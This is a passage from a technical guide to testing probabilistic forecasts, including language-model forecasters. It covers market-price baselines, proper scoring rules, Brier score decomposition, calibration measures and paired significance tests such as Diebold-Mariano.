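That test ended up comparing identical forecasts. Mohanty fitted the weight of the ratings on data from 2022 and allowed only zero or positive weights, reasoning that important news shouldn't reduce risk. All four fitted weights were zero, so the ratings had no effect on the forecasts. By then, Mohanty had already spent $16.17 on 856 later ratings that could not change the result. That is only a small amount, but the same mistake could be expensive in a larger study. Mohanty recommends fitting the weights first and checking that a change in the rating changes the forecast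 before buying the remaining ratings.

Allowing negative weights brought the ratings back into the forecasts but improved none of the four results. Mohanty then replaced the ratings with a count of relevant headlines. The count significantly improved the forecast of the size of SPY's movements, even after a correction for four comparisons, but it made two of the other three forecasts worse, so it is not a good forecasting method. Mohanty chose these extra analyses after seeing the main result, so they are weaker evidence, but they show why a more elaborate reading of the news should have to beat a headline count.

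### The market price

If a prediction-market contract pays $1 when an event happens, a price of $0.70 works as a forecast of about 70%. On sites where people state probabilities without trading, the median forecast can be used the same way.

How hard the market price is to beat depends on when the tester reads it. Douven scored prices from Manifold, a play-money market, at several dates for the same 208 questions. Prices from September 2024 scored 0.204 (lower is better), those from August 2025 scored 0.132, and the closing prices scored 0.098. The average forecast of the 15 language models scored 0.266. Closing prices reflect news that the models could not have seen, so the earlier prices are the fairer baseline, although the models did worse than those too.

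Even when the model and the market forecast at the same moment, the choice of moment can reverse the result. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models with the prices of 150 Kalshi contracts at five points between opening and closing. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a skill score of about 17% against the price just after opening and −83% against the price just before closing. These figures have no margins of error, but the direction makes sense because few people have traded when a market has just opened. The invented plan sets its forecasts for noon on the day after a question opens, when a market price would probably be easiest to beat.

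A market price is also less informative when few people trade. In Douven's data, about a quarter of the markets had no bets before the earliest models' training cut-offs. For these, Douven used the opening probability, which on Manifold is 50% unless the market's creator changes it. For many of those questions, the market baseline may have been almost the same as the always-50% baseline. A plan that uses market prices should set a minimum amount of trading and specify whether the price is the last trade or the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell.

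A baseline's score also depends on which questions are included. Tao and colleagues left out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, and the opening prices of the rest scored 0.215. The Polymarket prices used by Tiwari and colleagues scored about 0.060 after recalibration. Near-certain questions bring the average down, so the difference doesn't mean that one set of traders was better than the other.

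Traders may also know things that a model can't find. For a ForecastGym question about an album's first-week sales, the search results contained no projection above 46,000 units, but the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. A model could reason well from those search results and still score worse than the market. *Foresight Arena* estimates that a model's advantage over a busy market is likely to be only about 0.01 to 0.03. A lead of 0.020 over such a market would therefore be far more impressive than the invented model's lead of 0.020 over a constant.

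### When the model can read the price

A model that can see the market price can copy it, and Paleka and colleagues point out that this makes a claim to "match" human forecasters circular. Copying is a realistic concern because, according to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown on ForecastBench. Good Judgment has a commercial interest here because it sells forecasts by human experts, but it attributes the figure to the benchmark's operators.

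A model can get an impressive skill score against a weak baseline by copying prices. A program that repeated ForecastGym's opening prices would have a skill score of 14% against always answering 50%, but its score difference against the opening price would be zero on every question. If the model could have seen the price, the price should therefore be the baseline.

The alternative is to hide the price from the model. Lee and colleagues did this, and Tao and colleagues also removed search results that displayed the price. For ambitious benchmarks, Paleka and colleagues suggest instead giving the model the price and measuring how much better it does.

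A model can also be useful without beating the market price. If the market's forecast is 0.70 and the model's is 0.55, moving a fifth of the way from the market's forecast to the model's gives 0.67. This blend may be more accurate than either forecast. Tiwari and colleagues work out when blending helps. Let *d* be the model's forecast minus the market's, and *e* the market's forecast minus the outcome. The largest possible improvement in the Brier score from moving a fixed fraction of the way is the square of the average of *d* × *e*, divided by the average of *d*². If the model's disagreements with the market are unrelated to the market's errors, the average of *d* × *e* is zero and blending doesn't improve the score.

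On 4,974 questions, the best single language model scored 25% worse than the existing forecasts, which came mostly from markets and crowds. But a blend of those forecasts with forecasts from four models scored 3.35% better, with a 95% interval of 1.80% to 4.90%. The existing forecasts were recalibrated before the comparison, so the gain did not come merely from correcting a bias in them. On a later set of 1,173 questions, the estimated gain was similar, but its interval included zero. In a separate comparison, the models added about half as much value when they were shown the existing forecast first.

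Other attempts at blending have had mixed results. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the price beat the model on heavily traded markets, but that the best blend, which gave the model about a third of the weight, beat both. Tao and colleagues found no blend that beat the market. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026) found that adding a small statistical model to the final betting odds for 2,660 Italian football matches left the score unchanged to four decimal places. A developer who claims that a model "adds to the market" should test the blend against the price, using weights fitted on earlier questions.

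### Confidence in the model's own answers

Developers also test whether a model's probabilities distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The model answers a question, such as naming the capital of Australia, and gives a probability that its answer is correct. The event being predicted is a correct answer, so the base rate is the model's own accuracy.

The natural baseline is a constant equal to that accuracy, *a*, which scores *a*(1 − *a*). It represents a model that knows how often it is right but can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. Consider two invented models:

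| | Accuracy | Score of the constant | Score of the model's confidence | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 0.090 | 0.085 | 5.6% |
| Second model | 60% | 0.240 | 0.180 | 25% |

The first model has by far the better raw score, mainly because it gets more answers right. Its confidence adds little information beyond its overall accuracy, while the second model's confidence is much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Always answering 50% would be a useless baseline here, because a model that was right 90% of the time and stated 90% confidence in every answer would have a skill score of 64% against it, even though its confidence gave no indication of which answers were wrong.

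Subtracting one model's raw score from another's doesn't show which has more self-knowledge, because raw scores also depend on how accurate the models' answers are. If two models are asked for the capital of Australia and one answers "Canberra" and the other "Sydney", they are estimating the probabilities of different events, and only the first event happened. A paired test of the score difference has the same problem. A tester can instead compare each model with its own constant baseline. To compare the models directly, the tester can ask both how likely each answer on a shared list is to be correct, but this measures how well they judge answers in general rather than their own.

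As with other base rates, the accuracy should come from earlier questions, and using a separate rate for each subject makes the baseline harder to beat. Suppose the first model is right 98% of the time in geography and 82% of the time in chemistry, with equal numbers of questions in each. A baseline that used those two figures as its probabilities would score 0.0836, slightly better than the 0.085 scored by the model's own confidence.

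In forecasting, too, a model's track record can be a better guide than its stated confidence. Tiwari and colleagues checked whether either predicted when a language model would beat the existing forecast. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen win would rank above a randomly chosen loss, so guessing would score 0.5. Past performance scored 0.681, while the models' stated confidence scored between 0.463 and 0.501, no better than guessing.

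## Choosing the score, and why calibration alone does not show skill

The invented claim is based on the mean Brier score. Other measures of error would give different results, and under some of them a forecaster scores best by reporting a probability that differs from its actual estimate. The developer should therefore choose a score under which a forecaster does best by reporting its actual estimate.

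### Proper scoring rules

Suppose that an event has a probability *q* of happening and a forecaster states *p*. The Brier score will be (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and (*p* − *q*)² is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the lowest expected score by stating *q*. If *q* is 0.3, stating 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 0.5 gives 0.25 and stating 0 gives 0.30.

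A scoring rule is proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* how to build a strictly proper rule from any strictly convex function, so there are infinitely many to choose from.

Absolute error, the gap between forecast and outcome, is an improper score, although it looks simpler than the Brier score. If *q* is 0.3, the expected absolute error is 0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p*, or 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is lowest when *p* is 0. A forecaster who honestly reports 30% has an expected error of 0.42, while one who reports 0 has an expected error of 0.30. On the 400 invented questions, a program that called every event impossible would beat the base rate by the same margin under absolute error, but would lose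 to it under the Brier score, with 0.30 against 0.21.

The error rate, meaning the share of questions on which a forecaster was on the wrong side of 50%, is a proper score but not a strictly proper one. When an event's true probability *q* is 0.3, every forecast below 0.5 has the same expected error rate of 30%, so this measure can't distinguish a forecaster who says 0.30 from one who says 0.01.

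### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The main rival to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Probability given to an event that doesn't happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
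| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.90 and it does not happen, the penalty triples under the logarithmic score but grows little under the Brier score.

The logarithmic score suits users who act on very small or very large probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a flood is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%. An insurer that relied on this forecast would charge about a tenth of the right premium. The error raises the expected Brier score by only 0.00008, the same as saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50%. It raises the expected logarithmic score nearly ninety times as much as the 50.9% forecast does.

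The Brier score suits a test in which no single question should decide the result. In a test of 400 questions, the worst possible miss adds 0.0025 to the mean Brier score. With the logarithmic score, a forecast of 0.999 for an event that doesn't happen adds 0.017 to the mean, and a forecast of 1 makes the mean infinite. Testers usually prevent an infinite score by limiting forecasts to a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. The test plan has to specify that range, because narrowing it to 0.01 to 0.99 would cut the largest possible penalty from 6.9 to 4.6.

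The logarithmic score also has a statistical argument in its favor. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, point out that when one of two forecasters has exactly the right probabilities, the test most likely to detect this compares their total logarithmic scores. Small errors in the probabilities weaken this advantage only slightly. But language models can be badly overconfident, so I don't expect the argument to be a strong reason for choosing the logarithmic score here.

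### When proper scores disagree

Two strictly proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares daily forecasts for 2016 and 2017 of whether the sun would produce a flare above a certain strength the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193. But its logarithmic score was infinite, against Trinity's 0.587, because at least once it gave zero probability to the outcome that occurred.

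*Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) summarises the theory behind such disagreements. If two forecasters both use their information perfectly, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one does better under every strictly proper score. If the forecasters make mistakes, their ranking can depend on the score, because scores weight mistakes differently.

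A Murphy curve shows where the weights matter by plotting the average cost of relying on the forecasts at each decision threshold. For example, a satellite operator might switch to a safe mode whenever the forecast probability of a flare exceeds some threshold *θ*. If a missed flare costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the right threshold is 10%. The curve counts 2*θ* for every false alarm and 2(1 − *θ*) for every miss.

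Every proper score for yes/no questions is a weighted average of these costs over the thresholds. The Brier score weights them equally, so it equals the area under the curve. The logarithmic score weights them in proportion to 1/(*θ*(1 − *θ*)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%.

If one forecaster's curve is lower than another's at every threshold, that forecaster wins under every proper score. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* calls this situation rare, but the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) beat the Korean agency this way. The Korean and Dublin curves crossed, with Dublin's forecasts better for thresholds up to about 30% and the Korean ones better above 50%. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) introduced these curves, which are named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy. They are worth publishing alongside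 any single score because a buyer can compare forecasters at the threshold that matters to them. Because the curves are estimated from a limited number of questions, a small gap between two of them may be luck.

### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Murphy also showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts. The method sorts the questions into groups that received the same forecast and compares each group's forecast with the share of its questions that turned out yes. Then

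Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution.

Uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the overall share of yes answers, so it depends only on the questions. Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and the share of yes answers in its group. It measures error, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share of yes answers and the overall share, and higher is better. Larger groups count for more in both averages.

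The constant forecast of 0.30 puts all 400 invented questions in one group, and 30% of them turn out yes. Its reliability is 0, which means perfect calibration, and its resolution is also 0, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.210.

Now suppose that a rival forecaster gives 0.90 to a quarter of the questions and 0.05 to the rest:

| Forecast | Questions | Share that happen | Squared calibration gap | Squared distance from 30% |
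|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 75% | 0.0225 | 0.2025 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 15% | 0.0100 | 0.0225 |
| Weighted average | 400 | 30% | 0.0131 (reliability) | 0.0675 (resolution) |

The rival is overconfident in both directions, but its Brier score is 0.210 + 0.0131 − 0.0675, or 0.156. Its skill score against the constant is 26%, compared with 9.5% for the developer's model. The rival is far more skilful despite its worse calibration, because it separates the questions likely to turn out yes from those that aren't.

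Poor calibration still hurts some users. For example, a user for whom a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should act on any risk above 10%. If they trust the constant 0.30, they act on all 400 questions and get 280 false alarms. If they trust the rival, they act on only 100 and get 25 false alarms and 45 misses, which together are as bad as 430 false alarms. The rival's Murphy curve is higher (worse) than the constant's for thresholds between 5% and 15%, and again between 75% and 90%.

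This kind of error is often easy to repair. If results on earlier questions had shown that events happen 75% of the time when the rival forecasts 0.90 and 15% of the time when it forecasts 0.05, the developer could replace the forecasts with those rates, and the score would fall to 0.1425. The repaired forecasts would be at least as good as the constant at every threshold. Replacing the number in a constant forecast cannot add resolution, because every question would still get the same forecast.

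*Foresight Arena* applies the same arithmetic to two forecasters, splitting the score difference into the model's gains in resolution and reliability over the baseline. The invented model's lead of 0.020 could come from a resolution of 0.020 with perfect calibration, or from a resolution of 0.060 with a reliability of 0.040. The second case would be more promising, because recalibration could lower the model's score to about 0.150.

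### What a calibration measure can support

A reliability diagram plots the share of events that happened against the probability the forecaster gave them. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number. To compute it, a tester sorts the forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width, and averages the absolute gap between the mean forecast and the share of events that happened in each bin. The error is 0 for the constant 0.30 and 0.1125 for the rival, so a tester who ranked them by calibration error would choose the forecaster with no skill.

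Real models also rank differently on Brier score and calibration error. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight language models access to filtered web search and asked them 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had similar Brier scores, about 0.181 and 0.173, but their calibration errors were 0.110 and 0.058. Giving a small Qwen model search results improved its Brier score but raised its calibration error from 0.125 to 0.139. Two models trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities scored about as well as always answering 50%, although they had to answer without search.

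Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have a calibration error above zero in a test of this size, because the outcomes in each bin vary by chance. If 287 forecasts were spread evenly over ten bins, the expected error from chance alone would be about 0.06. GPT-6 Astra's 0.058 is consistent with perfect calibration, while Claude's 0.110 is probably too large to be due to chance alone. If a developer reports a calibration error without the number of questions, readers can't interpret it.

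The choice of bins matters as well. If a tester put all the rival's forecasts into one bin, the mean forecast would be 0.2625 and the share of yes answers 0.30, and the calibration error would fall from 0.1125 to 0.0375. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote a warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results", on purpose or not. They recommend an algorithm that merges neighbouring forecasts until the share of yes answers never falls as the forecast rises, which leaves the analyst no bins to choose. It gives these results for the solar flares, where the uncertainty was 0.211:

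| Forecaster | Brier score | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

Miscalibration corresponds to reliability, and discrimination to resolution. The Korean forecasts were almost as well calibrated as NOAA's but much less skilful. The Belgian forecasts had twice the miscalibration of the Korean ones but a better Brier score.

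A mixture of topics can hide miscalibration. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) cautions that breakdowns like Murphy's were made for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Among the 400 invented questions, half of the economic ones turn out yes, but only a fifth of those about ministers do. The constant forecast of 0.30 is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but badly calibrated on the economic questions.

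A good reliability diagram based on enough questions supports the claim that users can take a model's probabilities at face value on a similar mix of questions, while a bad one shows that the model needs recalibrating. Neither shows whether the model beats a baseline, so a developer who advertises calibration alone leaves that question open.

### Skill scores and the Brier Index

When the baseline is the base rate of the test questions, the skill score equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. For the rival this is (0.0675 − 0.0131)/0.210, which again gives 26%.

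*One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows that, for a forecaster that makes perfect use of the information behind its forecasts, the skill score equals the average probability it gives to events that happen minus the average it gives to events that don't. If the developer's model were such a forecaster, its skill score of 9.5% would mean average forecasts of about 37% for the events that happened and 27% for those that didn't. This modest separation is not obvious from the raw score of 0.190.

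Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls its own skill score proper, which is correct because its baseline gets the same score whatever happens. But a baseline that always forecasts 0.30 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster faces a single question, believes the probability is 0.50 and wants the best expected skill score against this baseline. The forecaster's score is divided by 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and by 0.49 if it does, so errors count for much more when it doesn't. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting about 0.16 instead of 0.50.

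Gneiting and Raftery note that for the Brier skill score this incentive fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. It doesn't fade if the tester calculates a skill score for each question and averages those, so the tester should average the model's scores and the baseline's scores before dividing one by the other. For a significance test, using the plain difference in scores avoids the problem.

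The Brier Index is another rescaling, which ForecastBench now uses for its leaderboard. It equals 100 × (1 − √(mean Brier score)), so a perfect forecaster gets 100 and always answering 50% gets 50. The invented model scores 56.4 and the baseline 54.2. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people find squared probabilities intuitive. They warn that it isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is always on the right side of 50%, but has an index of only 51.

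The index was first described as strictly proper, but that claim was withdrawn in March 2026 after readers objected. For a single question, the index is 100 times (1 minus the absolute error), and absolute error is an improper score. The mistake didn't affect ForecastBench's ranking, because the benchmark averages the Brier scores first, and taking the square root of the average doesn't change the order of the forecasters.

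Unlike a skill score, the index doesn't adjust for how difficult the questions are. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had the best index, 58.4. On a different set of 300 questions, only 22% of which turned out yes, a constant forecast at the base rate also scored 58.4. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, it subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score, then adds back an average difficulty. This helps when forecasters have answered different questions. In a paired comparison on the same questions, both forecasters get the same adjustment, so it cancels out of the score difference.

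### The forecaster's dilemma

A proper score protects against dishonest forecasts only if the tester scores all the questions or chooses among them without looking at the outcomes. People tend instead to judge forecasters after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to prison for failing to warn the public, though the scientists later won their appeal. Lerch and colleagues also cite newspaper profiles of economists who had predicted the financial crisis.

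If forecasts are scored only on disasters that happened, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster. Someone who gives 0.90 to all 400 invented questions has a poor Brier score of 0.57. But on the 120 questions that turned out yes, that forecaster scores 0.01, while the constant baseline scores 0.49. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma because a skilled forecaster must choose between being right on average and looking good after a catastrophe.

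They demonstrated this in a simulation with a quantity that was partly predictable and mostly random. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part exactly. An "extremist" had the same knowledge but always forecast a value 2.5 standard deviations higher. Over all 10,000 cases, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. Among the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The same reversal occurred when the forecasters gave full probability distributions and the researchers used proper scores. It disappeared when the quantity was highly predictable, because the perfect forecaster could then predict the extremes.

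A tester who cares mostly about rare, serious events can select questions by what was known on the forecast date, such as their topic. The tester can also keep every question and give more weight to the thresholds that matter, as with a Murphy curve. When Lerch and colleagues used proper scores weighted in this way, the perfect forecaster beat the extremist again. A developer's list of surprises that its model "called" has no such safeguard, because it omits the false alarms.

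### Scoring rules as training rewards

Developers also use scoring rules to train models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether the choice of rule changes how the trained model forecasts. The lead researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which makes the Foresight models, and their co-authors include the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock.

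They trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 questions built from news events. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability. Training then made the answers that scored better than the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Only the scoring rule differed between the copies. All five rules were strictly proper, so in theory the same honest probabilities would be best under each.

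On 965 new questions, a constant forecast at the base rate of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The results for the untrained model and three of the trained ones were:

| Training reward | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1861 | 0.110 |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.057 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.1653 | 0.043 |
| Beta(8,8), which mostly weights thresholds near 50% | 0.1731 | 0.095 |

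Training with the Brier score improved the model's Brier score by 0.0213 (95% interval 0.0118 to 0.0314), so the benefit of training is well established for these questions. The differences between the rewards are much less certain. At first, the Brier-trained model had the better Brier score and the log-trained model had the better logarithmic score. But when Turtel and colleagues repeated both kinds of training three times, the log-trained models were slightly better on average on both scores. The Brier scores of the three Brier-trained runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a spread nine times as large as the original gap between the two models.

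The log-trained models also had a lower average calibration error in the repeated runs, 0.043 compared with 0.066 for the Brier-trained models, although their worst run was slightly worse than the best Brier-trained run. On average, the two groups were equally good at ranking events that happened above events that didn't. The Beta(8,8) model improved its Brier score by 0.013 while its calibration error hardly changed, but the researchers trained it only once. They also used one base model and the same training settings for every reward, so the rewards could rank differently with another model or better-tuned settings.

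## Running the paired test

After the 400 invented questions resolve, the developer has two Brier scores for each, one for the model and one for the baseline. A paired test subtracts one score from the other on each question and compares the average difference with what luck alone would produce.

### The score difference on one question

Let *p* be the model's forecast, *b* the baseline's forecast and *y* the outcome, which is 1 or 0. The score difference is

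*d* = (*b* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)² = (*p* − *b*)(2*y* − *p* − *b*).

With the earlier forecasts of 0.60 and 0.30, this gives 0.30 × 1.10 = +0.33 if the outcome is yes and 0.30 × (−0.90) = −0.27 if it is no, as before.

Questions on which the two forecasts agree add nothing to the total, because the factor (*p* − *b*) is zero. For other questions, the total differs by 2|*p* − *b*| depending on whether the outcome is yes or no. This difference is 0.60 when the forecasts are 0.30 apart but only 0.06 when they are 0.03 apart, so a few large disagreements can determine the result of a test with hundreds of questions.

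If the event's true probability is *q*, the expected score difference is

(*b* − *q*)² − (*p* − *q*)².

The model gains on average whenever its forecast is closer to *q* than the baseline's, even if both are far from *q*. If *q* is halfway between the two forecasts, neither has an advantage. Nobody can observe *q* for a single event, but the average of *d* over many questions estimates the average of this expression.

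Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) worked out in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* how far luck in the outcomes can move that average. For the Brier score, the variance of *d* on one question is 4(*p* − *b*)²*q*(1 − *q*). Since *q*(1 − *q*) is at most 1/4, the variance is at most (*p* − *b*)². If the forecasts were 0.10 apart on all 400 questions, the standard error of the mean difference would be at most 0.10/√400, or 0.005. A developer can calculate this limit before any question resolves.

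Lai and colleagues applied the method to US National Weather Service forecasts of rain in Queens, New York, from June 2007 to March 2009. Forecasts made one day ahead had a Brier score of 0.125. Forecasts made two days ahead scored 0.021 worse, with a 95% interval of 0.011 to 0.031. Forecasts made seven days ahead scored only 0.007 worse than those made six days ahead, and the interval included zero.

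These intervals allow for luck in how the events turned out, but not in which events were in the test. A claim about a wider population of questions needs a standard error calculated from the observed spread of *d*, which reflects both.

### What pairing gains

Some questions are hard for every forecaster. The constant baseline scores much worse on the invented questions that turn out yes than on the rest, which gives its scores a standard deviation of 0.183. Suppose that the model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.22 and a correlation of 0.70 with the baseline's, because the model also tends to do worse on the questions that turn out yes. The variance of the difference is then

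0.183² + 0.22² − 2 × 0.70 × 0.183 × 0.22 ≈ 0.0255.

An analyst who treated the two sets of scores as separate samples would leave out the last term:

| | Separate samples | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the difference | 0.286 | 0.160 |
| Standard error over 400 questions | 0.0143 | 0.0080 |
| *z*, the mean difference of 0.020 divided by its standard error | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.16 | 0.012 |

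The forecasts and outcomes are the same in both columns. Without pairing, the developer would need about 1,280 questions to reduce the standard error to 0.0080. The p-value of 0.012 is correct only if the questions are independent. The paired 95% interval for the lead runs from 0.004 to 0.036, so the true lead could still be smaller than 0.01, the smallest lead the developer said would matter.

The difference between two forecasters can be significant even when their separate confidence intervals overlap. Here the baseline's interval runs from 0.192 to 0.228 and the model's from 0.168 to 0.212, but the difference is significant in the paired test. Jolliffe and Ebert, in *How do I know whether one forecast system performs significantly better than another?*, warn against the common habit of comparing forecasters by checking for overlap. In their example, two weather models forecast temperatures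 for 59 days, and their average errors differ by 0.9 degrees. The separate intervals overlap, but the interval for the difference, 0.9 ± 0.77, excludes zero.

Pairing reduces the standard error more when the two sets of scores are more strongly correlated. If both sets have the same standard deviation, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − correlation). The scores for Jolliffe and Ebert's temperature models had a correlation of only 0.2, so pairing reduced the standard error by about a tenth. A correlation of 0.875 would reduce it to about a third of its unpaired value. Their calculation treats 59 consecutive days as independent, although a model that gets a warm spell wrong will probably be wrong for several days in a row.

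### The Diebold-Mariano statistic

The Diebold-Mariano test divides the mean score difference by a standard error that allows for correlation over time. If the two forecasters are equally accurate on average, the resulting statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 0.05 level. The test remains the standard way to compare two forecasting methods, according to the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026).

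Forecasts that look several steps ahead usually produce correlated differences. Suppose that a model forecasts every trading day whether a share index will be higher three days later. One surprise in the market can affect three consecutive forecasts, so their errors are related. To allow for this, the test replaces the ordinary variance of *d* with the long-run variance,

*ω*² = *γ*₀ + 2(*w*₁*γ*₁ + *w*₂*γ*₂ + …),

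where *γ*₀ is the variance of *d*, *γ*₁ is the covariance between differences one day apart, *γ*₂ between those two days apart, and so on. The *w*s are weights. The standard error of the mean is *ω*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of forecasts.

If forecasters use their information well, errors in forecasts made *h* steps ahead should be unrelated once they are *h* or more steps apart. Diebold and Mariano therefore gave full weight to the covariances up to *h* − 1 steps apart and ignored the rest. A common alternative, the Bartlett weights, declines steadily with distance. Suppose that the index model makes 400 daily forecasts, with the same mean difference of 0.020 and standard deviation of 0.160 as before. If the correlation between differences is 0.6 at one day apart and 0.3 at two, the results are:

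| Treatment of the correlation | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.0080 | 2.5 |
| Full weights | 0.0134 | 1.5 |
| Bartlett weights of 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.0113 | 1.8 |

The lead is significant only if the analyst ignores the correlation. The other two rows also differ noticeably, so the analyst should specify in the test plan which weights to use.

The test assumes that the score differences are covariance stationary, meaning that their mean and variance stay the same over time and the covariance between any two depends only on how far apart they are in time. Diebold accepts that this is never exactly true but argues that it is often close enough, partly because both forecasters face the same surprises, which tend to cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. He recommends checking the assumption, starting with a plot of the differences over time.

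That plot is particularly useful for a language model, whose knowledge becomes outdated after its training cut-off. If the model beats the baseline by 0.04 in the first month but only matches it in the fourth, its average lead over the whole period is a poor guide to how it will do in the fifth.

The lag weights also require observations in a meaningful order, with roughly equal gaps between them. The invented questions have no such order, because many opened on the same day in March and they resolve at different times. Two questions about the same election could be far apart in the developer's list, and the weights would then leave out the link between them. Clustered standard errors, which group such questions together, suit this kind of test better.

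Most statistical software can run the Diebold-Mariano test as a regression of *d* on a constant, with standard errors that are robust to correlation over time. The estimated constant is the mean score difference. Diebold points out that the analyst can add other variables to the regression. For example, the coefficient on a variable that equals 1 for economic questions and 0 for the rest would show how much larger or smaller the model's lead is on economic questions than on others.

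### Short records and negative variances

With few forecasts, the test finds differences that aren't there more often than it should. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed the usual correction in 1997. It multiplies the statistic by

√[(*n* + 1 − 2*h* + *h*(*h* − 1)/*n*)/*n*]

and compares the result with a *t*-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a slightly higher threshold than the normal distribution. For 400 daily forecasts made three days ahead, the multiplier is 0.994 and makes no practical difference. For 16 quarterly forecasts made six quarters ahead, it is 0.66 and the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.13. A statistic of 2.5 would shrink to 1.6 and no longer be significant.

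A short record can also produce a negative estimate of the long-run variance, which makes the standard error impossible to calculate. For example, if the estimated correlations at one and two steps apart were −0.4 and −0.2, full weights would give a variance of [1 − 2(0.4 + 0.2)]*γ*₀ = −0.2*γ*₀. Diebold and Mariano expected negative estimates to be rare, but Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found them to be common in small samples. In their simulations of forecasts made six steps ahead, the estimate was negative more than 40% of the time with eight forecasts, about 20% of the time with 16, and rarely with 64.

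Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and the result significant in a two-sided test. With eight forecasts, that rule alone could produce false positives in more than 40% of tests. Treating every negative estimate as a non-significant result avoids this but makes real differences harder to detect. Bartlett weights never give a negative estimate. Harvey and colleagues compared methods for forecasts several steps ahead and found that a test by Coroneo and Iacone was the best overall. That test estimates the variance differently and has its own critical values.

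The analyst can also avoid estimating the long-run variance by dividing the record into a few long blocks, averaging the score differences in each, and running an ordinary *t*-test on the block averages. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, simulated two equally accurate forecasters making 100 forecasts of a very skewed quantity. In one case, a Diebold-Mariano test at the 0.05 level wrongly found a difference in 20% of samples, while a *t*-test on two blocks did so in 6%. But with two blocks, a *t*-statistic has to exceed 12.7 to be significant. With ten blocks, the threshold falls to 2.26, but shorter blocks are less likely to be independent of one another.

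### Permutation tests and the bootstrap

Some tests replace the normal approximation with repeated shuffling or resampling of the data:

| Method | Procedure | Main assumptions |
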